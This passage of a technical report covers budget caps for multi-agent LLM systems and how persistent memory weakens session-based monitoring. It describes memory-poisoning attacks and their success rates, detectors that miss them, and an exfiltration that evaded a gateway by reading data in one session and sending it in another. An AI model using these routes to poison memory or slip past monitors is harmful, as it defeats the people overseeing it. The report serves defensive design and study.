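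The catalogue can't show how common overruns are, because Khan looked for projects where people had complained about costs. In a second sample of 20 popular projects, chosen without cost-related search terms, 12 had qualifying reports, though only one person assessed them. Khan found no case in which developers fixed a fault before it had cost at least one user money.

### The race between checking and spending

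The 11 reports about parallel subagents involve an easily overlooked fault in how the program checks the budget. Before each call to a model, the program checks that the balance covers the estimated cost, but it records the actual cost only after the model answers. That can take many seconds, and in that time other subagents check a balance that doesn't yet include the call.

Suppose three subagents share a cap of 60, the estimate for each call is 31, and each call actually costs 23. (Khan's experiment used these numbers, in thousandths of a cent.)

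| Step | Event | Recorded spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A checks that 0 + 31 is at most 60 and starts its call | 0 |
| 2 | B makes the same check and starts | 0 |
| 3 | C makes the same check and starts | 0 |
| 4 | A's call ends | 23 |
| 5 | B's call ends | 46 |
| 6 | C's call ends | 69 |

Every check was correct when the program made it, but the total is 9 over the cap. The excess grows with the number of subagents. If 64 ran at once, they would spend 1,472, almost 25 times the cap.

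The remedy is to deduct the estimate before the call and refund the difference afterwards:

| Step | Event | Available balance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reserves 31 and starts | 29 |
| 2 | B and C each need 31 and have to wait | 29 |
| 3 | A's call ends at 23, and the program refunds 8 | 37 |
| 4 | B reserves 31 and starts | 6 |
| 5 | B's call ends at 23, and the program refunds 8 | 14 |
| 6 | C needs 31, and the program refuses | 14 |

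Two calls run, one after the other, and spend 46. The check and the deduction must be atomic, meaning that nothing else can happen between them. Otherwise two subagents could both check the budget before either reserves any of it, causing the same race condition again. Programs usually prevent this with a lock, which makes the second subagent wait until the first has finished reserving.

Khan tested several versions with three concurrent subagents and 30 trials each, using Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5:

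| Version | Cap | Calls made | Spent | Trials over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared balance, no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared balance, lock and reservation | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Equal split | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Equal split | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

The locked version made only one call because the refused subagents gave up instead of waiting for the refund. Splitting the cap of 60 equally gave each of the three subagents 20, less than the estimate of 31, so none could start. With a cap of 100, each had 33 and all three finished.

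The settings made the trials almost deterministic, so the 30 out of 30 result demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how often real programs fail this way. Khan also varied the cap and found that the unlocked version overspent only when three calls together exceeded it. With a cap of 69 or 100 it stayed within the limit, so a developer who tested it with a generous cap would see nothing wrong.

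Khan's solution uses Rust, a programming language whose compiler can stop a program from copying a value or reusing it after passing it on. If the budget is such a value, the faulty version doesn't compile. A locked counter in Python enforced the cap just as well, but a programmer can forget the lock. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter was enough.

### How much to reserve

A reservation protects the cap only if the call never costs more than the amount reserved. The program can estimate the input size from the length of the text and set a maximum output length. Khan's cautious default estimate reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average. Using the provider's token counter reduced this to between 1.0 and 1.1 times, but added about 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call.

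Overestimating the cost of calls reduces how many can run in parallel. If a call costs $1 but the program reserves $6, a budget of $60 allows ten calls at once instead of sixty. Refunds free most of the money later, but the program can't spend the last $5, because every new call needs a $6 reservation. When Khan added the method to an existing agent framework and set a cap of five cents, the agent completed 22 of 40 tasks before the program refused the rest. The agent had spent 4.04 cents, leaving about a fifth of the budget unspent.

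The estimate can also be too low. Khan warns that the output maximum doesn't cover the hidden reasoning billed for some reasoning models, and recommends the provider's own controls as the main limit for those models. Without a reliable upper bound, a program can only stop the next call. In one of Ye and Tan's tests, an agent used 56,000 tokens on a budget of 40,000 before their system halted it. They also reported no violations of the total budget in 50 trials, but they checked only that the agents' allowances never added up to more than the total, and an agent can still overspend its allowance.

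Several common tools check their limits only after a call has finished. Khan tested five of these or similar controls against advance reservation, using an agent stuck in a retry loop. All five exceeded a two-cent cap in all 30 trials, while advance reservation never did. Three of the five limited the number of steps, which is a poor substitute for a spending cap because the cost of a step varies widely. In a related test with a lower cap, step limits let spending reach almost 14 times the cap.

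After a crash, the program may not know whether a call went through. If it refunds the reservation but the provider has already charged for the call, the budget allows the same money to be spent again. The runtime in *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) refunds a reservation in full only if the call is known not to have started. If the outcome is unclear and no better measurement exists, it charges the maximum. *AESP* (Wang, 2026), a protocol for payments by agents, likewise keeps the reservation once a signed payment has left the system, since the agent could still send it. These rules protect the cap, but a lost reply can use up budget even when no money was spent.

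Even a reliable cap can reduce the amount of useful work agents complete. Ye and Tan gave agents 70 programming problems, once with a budget of 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds of revision, and once with no token budget and up to six rounds. The budgeted agents used 90% fewer tokens but solved 52.9% of the problems instead of 60.0%. The difference in solve rate was not statistically significant, though 70 problems could easily be too few to detect a real loss of that size.

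### A shared balance or separate allowances

There are two sound ways to keep many subagents within one budget. The subagents can draw on one shared balance using atomic reservations, or each parent can give its children separate allowances and deduct them from its own.

A shared balance lets subagents use money that others don't need, but one busy subagent can leave little for the rest. In a test with four subagents, Khan's shared pool stayed within its cap, and the subagents completed 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls. Separate allowances guarantee each subagent its share but can leave money unused, as the equal split of 60 did. Ye and Tan reduce this problem by holding back 10–15% of the budget at the start and returning unused allowances to a common pool.

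The two can also be combined. Zhang's runtime charges each action to the agent that takes it and to all of that agent's ancestors. With this accounting, three children could each have a limit of 60 under a parent with a limit of 100. One child could use more than a third of the 100 if the others used less, but the three together couldn't exceed it.

With separate allowances, the rule is that an agent's own spending plus its children's allowances never exceeds its own allowance. Let *b*(A) be the allowance of agent A and *s*(A) its own spending, including reservations for calls still in progress. Then at all times

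*s*(A) + the sum of *b*(C) over A's children C ≤ *b*(A)

*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (Talluri, Anne and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule of this form to prove that the whole tree stays within the root's budget. The proof is by induction, starting with the agents that have no children. Let *T*(A) be the total that agent A and all its descendants spend.

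1. If A has no children, then *T*(A) = *s*(A), which is at most *b*(A).
2. Suppose every child C of some agent A satisfies *T*(C) ≤ *b*(C). Then *T*(A), which is *s*(A) plus the sum of the *T*(C), is at most *s*(A) plus the sum of the *b*(C). By the rule, that is at most *b*(A).
3. Applying step 2 one level at a time extends the result up to the root.

If each subagent's allowance comes out of its parent's, adding subagents doesn't raise the total limit. In the earlier tree, 85 agents with separate caps of 100 tool calls each could make 8,500 calls in total. If the root had 100 calls to divide among them, the same 85 agents could make at most 100.

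The rule also works for several resources at once, as long as it holds for each of them. In an example from Talluri and colleagues, a parent divides work among three children:

| | Rounds | Calls | Tokens | Seconds | Retries | Handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's budget | 30 | 100 | 500,000 | 300 | 5 | 3 |
| Child 1 | 15 | 50 | 100,000 | 120 | 2 | 1 |
| Child 2 | 5 | 15 | 10,000 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
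| Child 3 | 10 | 35 | 50,000 | 60 | 2 | 1 |
| Left for the parent | 0 | 0 | 340,000 | 90 | 0 | 1 |

The plan satisfies the rule, but the parent has no rounds or calls left for its own work, even though it still has 340,000 tokens.

Talluri and colleagues check the whole plan before the first model call. The check takes time proportional to the number of agents and the links between them. If agents decide during a run to start more subagents, the system has to repeat the check each time. The proof also assumes the cost of every tool call is known in advance. If costs vary at random, the guarantee covers only the expected total, or holds only with high probability.

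### What breaks the guarantee

A shared budget doesn't hold if retries aren't deducted from it. If a parent gives a child a budget of 40, the child may use all of it and fail. If the scheduler then gives each replacement a new 40 without deducting it from any budget, five such attempts use 200 in total. Talluri and colleagues therefore deduct retries from the same parent's pool.

Negative allowances can also break a shared budget. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a Python library that deducts each child's allowance from its parent's. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so a parent with 100 could give one child −50, which raised its own allowance to 150, and then give all 150 to a second child. The two children's allowances still add up to 100, but together they can spend 150, because the first child can't spend less than 0. Version 0.0.4 fixed this. The library also forbids unlimited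 allowances for children of a limited parent.

When a child agent finishes, its parent must get back only the unspent part of the child's allowance. If the child spends 50 of the 60 it received and the parent gets back all 60, the parent can allocate the spent 50 again. The agent system in *L3M* (2026) lends budgets to children and returns the loans when the children finish. The paper's stated bound covers only one batch of loans at a time, so it does not by itself limit the total over several batches.

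Starting an agent from a saved copy can restore money that has already been spent. If a system saves an agent with 80 left, lets it spend 70, and then starts a new agent from the saved copy, the new agent has 80 again. In Zhang's runtime, the new agent has to reserve its budget from what its parent has left at that moment, which is 10 in this example.

The proof also relies on each agent having a single parent. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) points out that separate branches of work can meet again, for example at a final reviewer. If two branches each contribute 20 to the reviewer and the system later refunds the full 40 to each, the total budget grows by 40. The system has to track how much of the budget came from each branch, even after the work has merged.

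Setting a separate limit for each currency doesn't cap an agent's total spending. Wang's payment protocol keeps a separate total for each digital asset and doesn't convert between them, so an agent with a limit worth $100 in each of five assets can spend $500 in all.

A new root budget for each session has the same weakness as any other per-session cap, so the root budget has to belong to something that outlasts a session, such as a customer's account or a long-running task. An agent that resumes work from its notes after a reset has to draw on the same root budget as before.

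### Limits on depth and irreversible actions

A subagent can do serious damage without spending much. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes six limits that pass from a parent agent to its subagents. They cap the levels of delegation, the total damage the agents may risk, the number of irreversible actions, the sensitivity of the data, the extent to which agents combine work across domains, and spending on computing. A gateway outside the model checks every action, so an agent can't raise its own limits.

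Some of these limits apply to a level and others to a total. A limit on depth stops endless chains of delegation but does little to control the number of agents. The tree of 85 agents has three levels below the root, and it would have more than a million agents if each parent had 100 children instead of four. A limit on irreversible actions works like a spending budget, except that nobody can undo a sent payment or restore a deleted backup. In a test with a maximum of two transfers, the gateway blocked the third.

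For potential damage, each resource has a score between 0 and 1, which Muruaga calls its blast radius. An agent may use a resource only if its score fits within what remains:

remaining = limit − amount already used

A subagent's limit can't be higher than its parent's, and everything the parent has already used counts against it, so the subagent never has more left than its parent had when the subagent started. It can also access only resources that its parent could use. The set of accessible resources therefore never grows down the chain, and someone who takes over a subagent can reach no more than its parent could.

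This proof compares each agent with its parent, so it doesn't by itself limit what several children do together. If a parent with two transfers left starts three children and each child keeps its own count, the children can make six transfers in total. To stay within the limit, they need to share one counter with atomic updates or have the two transfers divided among them. Muruaga requires the system to update the count before each action and, for rules about combinations of actions, to admit concurrent requests one at a time.

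Those rules address harm that a sum cannot measure. A company can forbid an agent from both reading a confidential document and sending an external message in the same session, even if it allows either action alone. In 544 simulated attempts to steal data, the full list of forbidden pairs blocked every attempt. With one pair missing, 39.9% succeeded. The complete system reduced the completion rate for ordinary tasks by 8.6 percentage points, even with simulated human approval for actions that needed it.

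The counters and the action history cover only one session. Muruaga tried 24 attack variants on the system, which blocked 23. The one that succeeded read the data in one session and sent it in another.

A budget can also limit the chance of harm. If each of 85 agents independently has a 1% chance of causing an irreversible failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 57%. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026) proposes a shared budget for this probability across a tree of agents. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) explains that the system holds the budget in reserve and deducts from it when a branch is about to do something irreversible. Agents that only read or plan therefore use none of it.

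The probability that at least one action causes harm is never more than the sum of the individual probabilities. A budget of 5% therefore allows five actions with a risk of 1% each, whichever agents take them and whether or not their failures are independent. But someone has to estimate the risk of each action, taking into account what has already happened. If the real risk is 3% instead of 1%, the same five actions could have a combined risk of up to 15%.

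### One limit across many servers

A lock works well when all subagents run in one program. But a large service runs on many servers, often in different countries, and each must check whether a request fits within the shared limit. The simplest exact method is one central counter that every server reserves from. Each request then waits for a round trip to the counter, and if the counter fails, no server can safely admit anything.

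Servers can avoid the wait by each keeping a fixed share of the limit, but this wastes capacity when demand is uneven. Suppose a token bucket allows bursts of 10 requests and refills at 10 tokens a second, and the service splits it equally between two servers. If ten requests reach one server at once, five pass immediately and the other five wait between 0.2 and 1 second. The original bucket would have let all ten through immediately. *When Two is Worse Than One* (2019) proved that splitting a token bucket always increases the total waiting time, even if the combined rate and burst size stay the same.

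A third approach is to let servers count locally and regularly exchange their totals. *Cloud Control with Distributed Rate Limiting* (Raghavan, Vishwanath and colleagues, 2007) presented limiters that do this to enforce one rate for internet traffic across several sites. In one method, each site estimates total demand from messages it exchanges with other sites, then randomly drops the same fraction of its own traffic as the fraction of total demand that exceeds the limit. If the limit is 1,000 packets a second and total demand is 1,250, every site drops 20% of its packets. Another method divides the limit among sites in proportion to their demand.

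The shared total is always slightly out of date, which brings back the race between checking and spending. Suppose ten servers each admit 100 requests a second and exchange totals once a second. They could admit up to 1,000 requests over the limit before the next exchange. Exchanging totals ten times a second would reduce the excess to about 100 but require ten times as many messages.

A service can avoid exceeding the limit by handing out small allowances, often called leases. Each server might reserve 100 requests from the central budget, admit requests locally until it has used them, and then reserve more. This is the same design as a parent that divides its allowance among children, so the same proof applies. Ten servers can never exceed the total, but one may have to refuse a request while the other nine hold up to 900 unused requests. Smaller leases leave fewer requests unused but require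 servers to contact the central counter more often. Khan recommends a service of this kind for budgets that span several servers, because a lock or a Rust value protects a budget only within one program.

The central counter is more practical for agents than for ordinary web traffic. If a model call takes five seconds, an extra 80 milliseconds to reserve its cost makes the call less than 2% slower. The delay matters more for quick operations, such as reading thousands of small files, so leases suit those better.

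The service must also decide what to do when a server loses contact with the counter. Guan (2026), in *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems*, prefers to keep answering requests and accept that the counts may be wrong for a while. This is reasonable for a rate limit, since a short burst above the limit usually does little harm and the count resets in the next window. It is a poor choice for a limit of two bank transfers, because two servers that lose contact could each allow two. Muruaga's gateway refuses an action when the information it needs is missing or unclear. That rule stops agents during an outage, so a service might apply it only to irreversible actions and let cheap, harmless work continue on local allowances.

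## What does persistent memory change for a monitor that works by session?

Many agents now have persistent memory, so they can store information in one session and read it in a later one. This breaks three assumptions behind judging each session separately: that nothing carries over from earlier sessions, that the reasons for the agent's behaviour lie within the session, and that a limit on the session also limits the task.

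Without memory they hold fairly well. By default, each session of Anthropic's hosted agents starts with a fresh context, and whatever the agent built up is gone when the session ends, according to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, described what memory adds. Before session *t*, the memory system searches its contents for text that suits the user's request, and after the session it updates them:

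*c*ₜ = ρ(*M*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ)

*M*ₜ = *U*(*M*ₜ₋₁, τₜ)

Here *x* is the request, *M* the contents of the memory, *c* the retrieved text the model sees, and τ the record of the session. The system searches the memory with the function ρ and updates it with the function *U*.

Session 40 therefore starts with *c*₄₀, which may include text from any of the 39 earlier sessions. Its log contains that text but may not show where it came from. If the text is a list of unfinished work, the agent can also continue where session 39 stopped, under a new limit.

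### Forms of carried state

Information can also pass between sessions outside an agent's memory. Azarafrooz gives the examples of a changed database row and a job in a scheduler's queue, which often have no link to the request that produced them.

| Form | How it reaches a later session | What that session's log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Notes files | the agent opens them when it starts | a file read and the text |
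| Searchable store | software adds the best matches to the request | the text, often without its source |
| Shared workspace | another agent or user opens the file | an ordinary file read |
| Side effects, such as database rows or scheduled jobs | a program reads the row, or the job starts | a value, or a session that no user began |

In one of Azarafrooz's examples, a secret value from a configuration file becomes neutral prose in a weekly digest, with nothing to mark it as secret. A later session then sends it out with a status update.

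A monitor often cannot read all the state a session might use. A memory store hosted by Anthropic can hold 2,000 entries of about 25,000 tokens each, or about 50 million tokens, and a session can have eight stores. Anthropic's separate memory tool keeps files on the customer's systems, so Anthropic sees only the parts that pass through a session.

### Work that resumes from notes

Ordinary long projects depend on information carried over from earlier sessions. Anthropic's *Memory tool* recommends that the agent set up a progress log and a checklist of features in the first session of a software project, then read both at the start of each later session and update the log at the end. The standard instructions also tell the agent to assume that its context could be reset at any moment.

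Under this pattern, a cap on turns or tokens in one session limits only a slice of the task. Notes also make each slice more productive. If a task needs *W* tokens of work, the cap is *C* tokens a session, and the agent spends *o* tokens getting up to speed each time, the task takes

*W*/(*C* − *o*)

sessions, rounded up. Suppose the task needs 1.9 million tokens and the cap is 100,000. An agent that has to spend 60,000 tokens re-reading the code each time needs 48 sessions. If good notes reduce that to 5,000, it needs 20. Without notes, a cap below 60,000 would have stopped the task altogether, so a developer who adds memory may be removing a limit without noticing.

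The number of sessions a job takes also depends on the model. In an engineering post on long-running agents, Anthropic explained that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up too early as its context filled, so the company's software cleared the context and started a fresh agent with a handoff file. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't have this problem, so Anthropic ran a whole build as one continuous session and let the software summarise the older parts. A limit of 200 turns per session might never affect the version with handoffs but stop the continuous one halfway.

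Even in a continuous session, a monitor that reads only the model's current context can miss the beginning if a summary has replaced it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites tests in which such summaries kept an average of 17% of the user's constraints. A monitor needs the full transcript to check whether the agent obeyed those constraints.

### Poisoned memory

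Memory poisoning happens when an agent stores untrusted text in one session and that text influences a later one. The text might come from a web page, an email or a tool's output. Anthropic warns that the agent reads such text as trusted memory in later sessions.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of security risks, includes "Memory and Context Poisoning" (ASI06) in its top ten for agentic applications. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* summarises the entry as planting false knowledge, biasing an agent's logic or triggering hidden behaviour across sessions or agents.

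OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes a real case. Researchers at Cisco found that malicious content in a software project could get into Claude Code's persistent memory during routine setup, then affect its behaviour in other projects and after a restart. Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt, the instructions a model gives the most weight. This closed the route Cisco had found, but the agent still had a memory.

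Some memory poisoning attempts are commercial. Roval AI's *Agent memory poisoning* cites a Microsoft report of 50 attempts in 60 days, involving 31 companies, to bias the recommendations of AI assistants.

Dash, Ge and colleagues (*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, 2026) ran 3,240 test cases on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, to find out how often memory poisoning works. They put malicious text in material the agent processed during a task, then checked its memory for the text. If the text was there, they asked a related question in a new session.

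| Agent | Text entered memory | Stored text affected the later session | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 34% | 17% | about 5% |
| Hermes | 67% | 65% | about 43% |

The last column multiplies the two rates for each type of attack and averages the products. Hermes saves information more freely and loads its memory at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent chooses to. These features make Hermes better at remembering but also easier to poison. Both agents used the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, which is well behind the best current models, so the rates may not apply to newer agents.

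Yang and colleagues compared five memory systems in 155 runs of up to 60 task sessions each, inserting malicious text only once per run. All five were vulnerable, though to very different degrees.

With persistent memory, the cause of harm can be in one session's log and the harm itself in another's. A session may store text that later causes harm without doing anything harmful itself, and the later session that acts on that text may begin with an innocent request. If the monitor adds the harm to the later user's suspicion score, it penalises the victim. When several people share the memory store, a different user's session may have let the text in.

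### One entry in two sessions

In a test case from *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), an agent saves a confidential revenue forecast to memory on day 1. On day 4, a user asks for an operations report, and the agent retrieves the forecast and uses it in the report. The system the paper describes saves labels for the source with the memory and reloads them in the later session.

This is what ordinary session logs might contain, and what a record linking the two sessions could add:

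| Day | Event | Session log | Linked record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | agent reads the forecast | a file read | source and "confidential" label |
| 1 | agent stores a note | a memory write | entry number, with the label copied |
| 4 | user asks for a report | a routine request | nothing new |
| 4 | agent retrieves the note | the note's text | same entry number and label, and a link to day 1 |
| 4 | agent writes the report | a file write | a warning that it includes confidential material |

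A reviewer with only the day 4 log might conclude that the figure was public or that the model had made it up. With only the day 1 log, the reviewer would see an agent taking notes. The linked record lets an automatic rule stop the report before anyone receives it.

### Screening at writing and at reading

Screening can take place when the agent stores an entry or when it retrieves one. Dash and colleagues tested four existing detectors of hidden instructions on memory attacks:

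| Detector | Attacks flagged | Harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 68% | 1% |
| CommandSans | 52% | 45% |
| PIGuard | 38% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 23% | 53% |

PromptArmor, which uses a large language model, caught 84% of attacks with recognisable signs, such as explicit commands, but only 42.5% of those that read like ordinary facts. Adapting it to memory attacks did not help.

The problem is worse when the stored text is false but contains no instructions. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, added 360 false entries to a memory holding long chat histories, about 1.2% of its contents. Each gave a wrong answer to a question the user would later ask. The system's screening had caught 83% of hidden instructions in another test, but it blocked none of the 360 entries because it could not recognise a false statement without the true one to compare it with.

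Karunanidhi then tried to protect the memory at reading. The system ranks entries by a weighted sum of their similarity to the question and the trustworthiness of their source. On the trust scale, the user's own conversations score 0.7 and untrusted material scores 0. If *w*ₛ is the weight on similarity and *w*ₜ the weight on trust, an untrusted entry ranks above one from the user when its advantage in similarity is more than

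0.7*w*ₜ/*w*ₛ

With the product's default weights of 0.60 and 0.15, this margin is 0.175. The false entries had an advantage of 0.32 because their wording resembled the questions, so they still got through. Weights of 0.45 and 0.35 raise the margin to 0.544. These are the results for 120 questions:

| Memory | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No false entries | 85.0% |
| False entries, no defence | 30.0% |
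| False entries, default weights | 31.7% |
| False entries, more weight on trust | 47.5% |

Another test involved no attack, but the correct answers came from untrusted sources. The system answered 85.8% of questions correctly without the defence and 4.2% with the heavier weight on trust, because that weight excluded every entry that contained an answer. Karunanidhi's company makes the system, which makes these unflattering results somewhat more credible.

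Karunanidhi suggests capping the share of retrieved entries that can come from untrusted sources, but has not tested this. A cap would still let a useful untrusted entry through when nothing better existed. In the main test, the three false entries per question took up 20% of the 15 places, so a 20% cap would have excluded none of them.

Screening also affects ordinary users. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four defences on conversations that contained no attack. A model that checked each message before storage blocked 0.4% of messages and added 1.5% to token use. Another check, run when memories were read, dropped 2.2% of the memories it judged and added 3.0% to token use. Because each question retrieved ten memories, 14.9% of questions lost at least one. A blind audit found no good reason for 48 of 50 sampled drops.

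Accuracy did not measurably fall, although the test could have missed a drop of a few percentage points. The study provides little evidence about the downsides of checking sources, because its software treated every message as coming from the user, so the check never triggered.

Checking memory entries one at a time has the same weakness as checking requests one at a time. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026) cites an attack that defeated such checks with harmless-looking fragments. Some detectors look for suspicious patterns of behaviour instead. The paper also cites a warning that these detectors, though they did well in tests, would almost always flag harmless use that follows the same pattern.

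### Recording the source of every entry

If each memory entry records its source, a monitor can judge more than the entry's wording. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) argues that trust based on wording is easy to game, because a confident false statement scores well. It instead uses the lower of a source score and a content score. If a web page has a source score of 0.3 and its confident wording earns a content score of 0.9, the entry gets 0.3.

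The label has to survive when the agent rewrites its memory. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) warns that an agent's own summary can remove the sign that a statement came from an untrusted website. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of a related failure. In 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, merging memories dropped the source's restrictions on how a claim could be used. Storing a label for each entry's authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

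Shah and Kathrotia specify what the software around the model should record when an agent uses its memory. The software keeps these records because the model's own account of what it read might be wrong. When the agent stores an entry, the record identifies the source text, its labels, the writer and the result of any check. When the agent merges entries, the record lists the originals and any that are no longer valid. When the agent recalls an entry, the record includes a fingerprint of the text and the decision to admit it. Each record also contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so later changes can be detected.

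In 240 test runs with deliberate faults, the records showed violations that did not appear in logs of tool calls alone. The simple checks took microseconds. Some other checks need a model, for example to assign an authority label, which takes longer and gives an attacker another target.

Trust labels can also spread too far. If a summary takes the lowest trust level among its sources, a summary of fifty trusted messages and one untrusted web page is labelled untrusted. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately or tracking the source of each claim, which means keeping more records.

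### Expiry, separation and change logs

Making memory entries expire limits how long a bad one can do harm. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes a system that gives each entry a trust score when the agent stores it, lowers the score with age, and ignores entries below a threshold. Old facts can do harm even without an attacker. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which, once facts had changed, a memory that never removed the outdated ones did worse than no memory.

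If trust in an entry falls with age, a newly poisoned entry has lost none yet, while a correct entry from last year may have lost most of it. Anthropic suggests periodically clearing files that nobody has opened for a long time, but this would not remove a poisoned file that the agent reads every day. Rewriting can also keep a bad entry alive. If entries expire after 30 days and the agent rewrites a bad one on day 25, the new version could last until day 55 unless it keeps the original date.

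Giving each user a separate memory store limits how many people one bad entry can reach. If 1,000 users share a store that every session can change, one poisoned session may affect all of them, rather than just one user. But with separate stores, an agent can't apply a lesson from one user's work to another's, and may repeat the same mistake with each user. Anthropic recommends read-only access for shared reference material, although its stores allow writing by default.

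A log of changes helps customers repair bad entries in memory. Anthropic's hosted memory stores save a version for every change and record which session made it, so a customer can trace a bad entry to that session and restore the earlier text. Anthropic keeps old versions for 30 days and recent ones for longer.

Restoring an entry doesn't undo what the agent did after reading it, and it may leave copies behind. Yang and colleagues distinguish persistence, where the agent retrieves the original bad entry, from propagation, where it retrieves new or rewritten entries that contain the same content. To deal with propagation, a reviewer needs to know which sessions read the bad entry and what they stored afterwards. The version history records only writes, so the reviewer also needs the session logs.

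If a provider deletes session logs after 30 days, a memory entry from January can still influence the agent in June, when nobody can check what the agent was reading as it wrote the entry. Shah and Kathrotia therefore recommend keeping the relevant parts of a session for as long as the memory based on them exists. That would conflict with zero data retention and with short deletion periods. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent state, found that if nobody recorded where a memory's contents came from, auditors can inspect only the current contents.

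### Budgets that outlast a session

A provider could attach the budget for resumed work to the memory store that holds the progress log, so the balance carries over between sessions.

Honest customers also change memory stores. Anthropic suggests adding a new store when an old one has outgrown its purpose, and its tool for tidying memories puts the result in a new store. If every new store came with a new budget, this routine maintenance would reset the limit, so the new store should inherit what remains of the old one's budget. But sessions should not have to share a budget just because they read the same reference material, since a read-only company handbook might be attached to 500 unrelated sessions.

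The agent must not be able to edit the balance. Shah and Kathrotia keep approvals and audit records in a separate store that the agent can't change, and that store could also hold the balance. The system should treat scheduled jobs the same way as notes. If an agent schedules a job for midnight, the system should charge the job's spending to the task that created it, even though the job runs in a new session.

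When the notes are stored on the customer's own computers, the provider has no store to attach a budget to. It can still cap the account, but the customer's software has to track the total for each task.

### How memory helps reviewers and users

Memory can also make a monitor's work easier. A progress log describes in one place what an agent has done and plans to do next, which the monitor might otherwise have to piece together from dozens of transcripts. Sessions that write to the same private store very probably belong to the same task, and a shared store is better evidence of this than a shared payment card or internet address. A provider could use it to decide which sessions to pool.

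The notes are an incomplete record, though, because the agent keeps them to do its job, not to inform a reviewer. *MemAudit* (2026) tested how much hidden information about simulated users could be recovered from agents' memories. The agents completed nearly all their tasks, but even the full memory allowed only moderate recovery, and the usual search for the best matches recovered much less. Notes can also be wrong, so a reviewer should compare them with logs of the agent's actions.

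Turning memory off would prevent poisoning through stored notes, but the agent would also lose what it had learned. In Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, Rakuten reported 97% fewer first-pass errors, 27% lower cost and 34% lower latency, and the document company Wisedocs reported 30% faster verification. These are customers' own figures, and the product announcement doesn't explain how they made the comparisons.

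A ban would not stop all state from carrying over between sessions either. A customer could save an agent's progress report and paste it into the next session. The monitor would receive it as part of an ordinary request, with no entry number, source label or history of changes.
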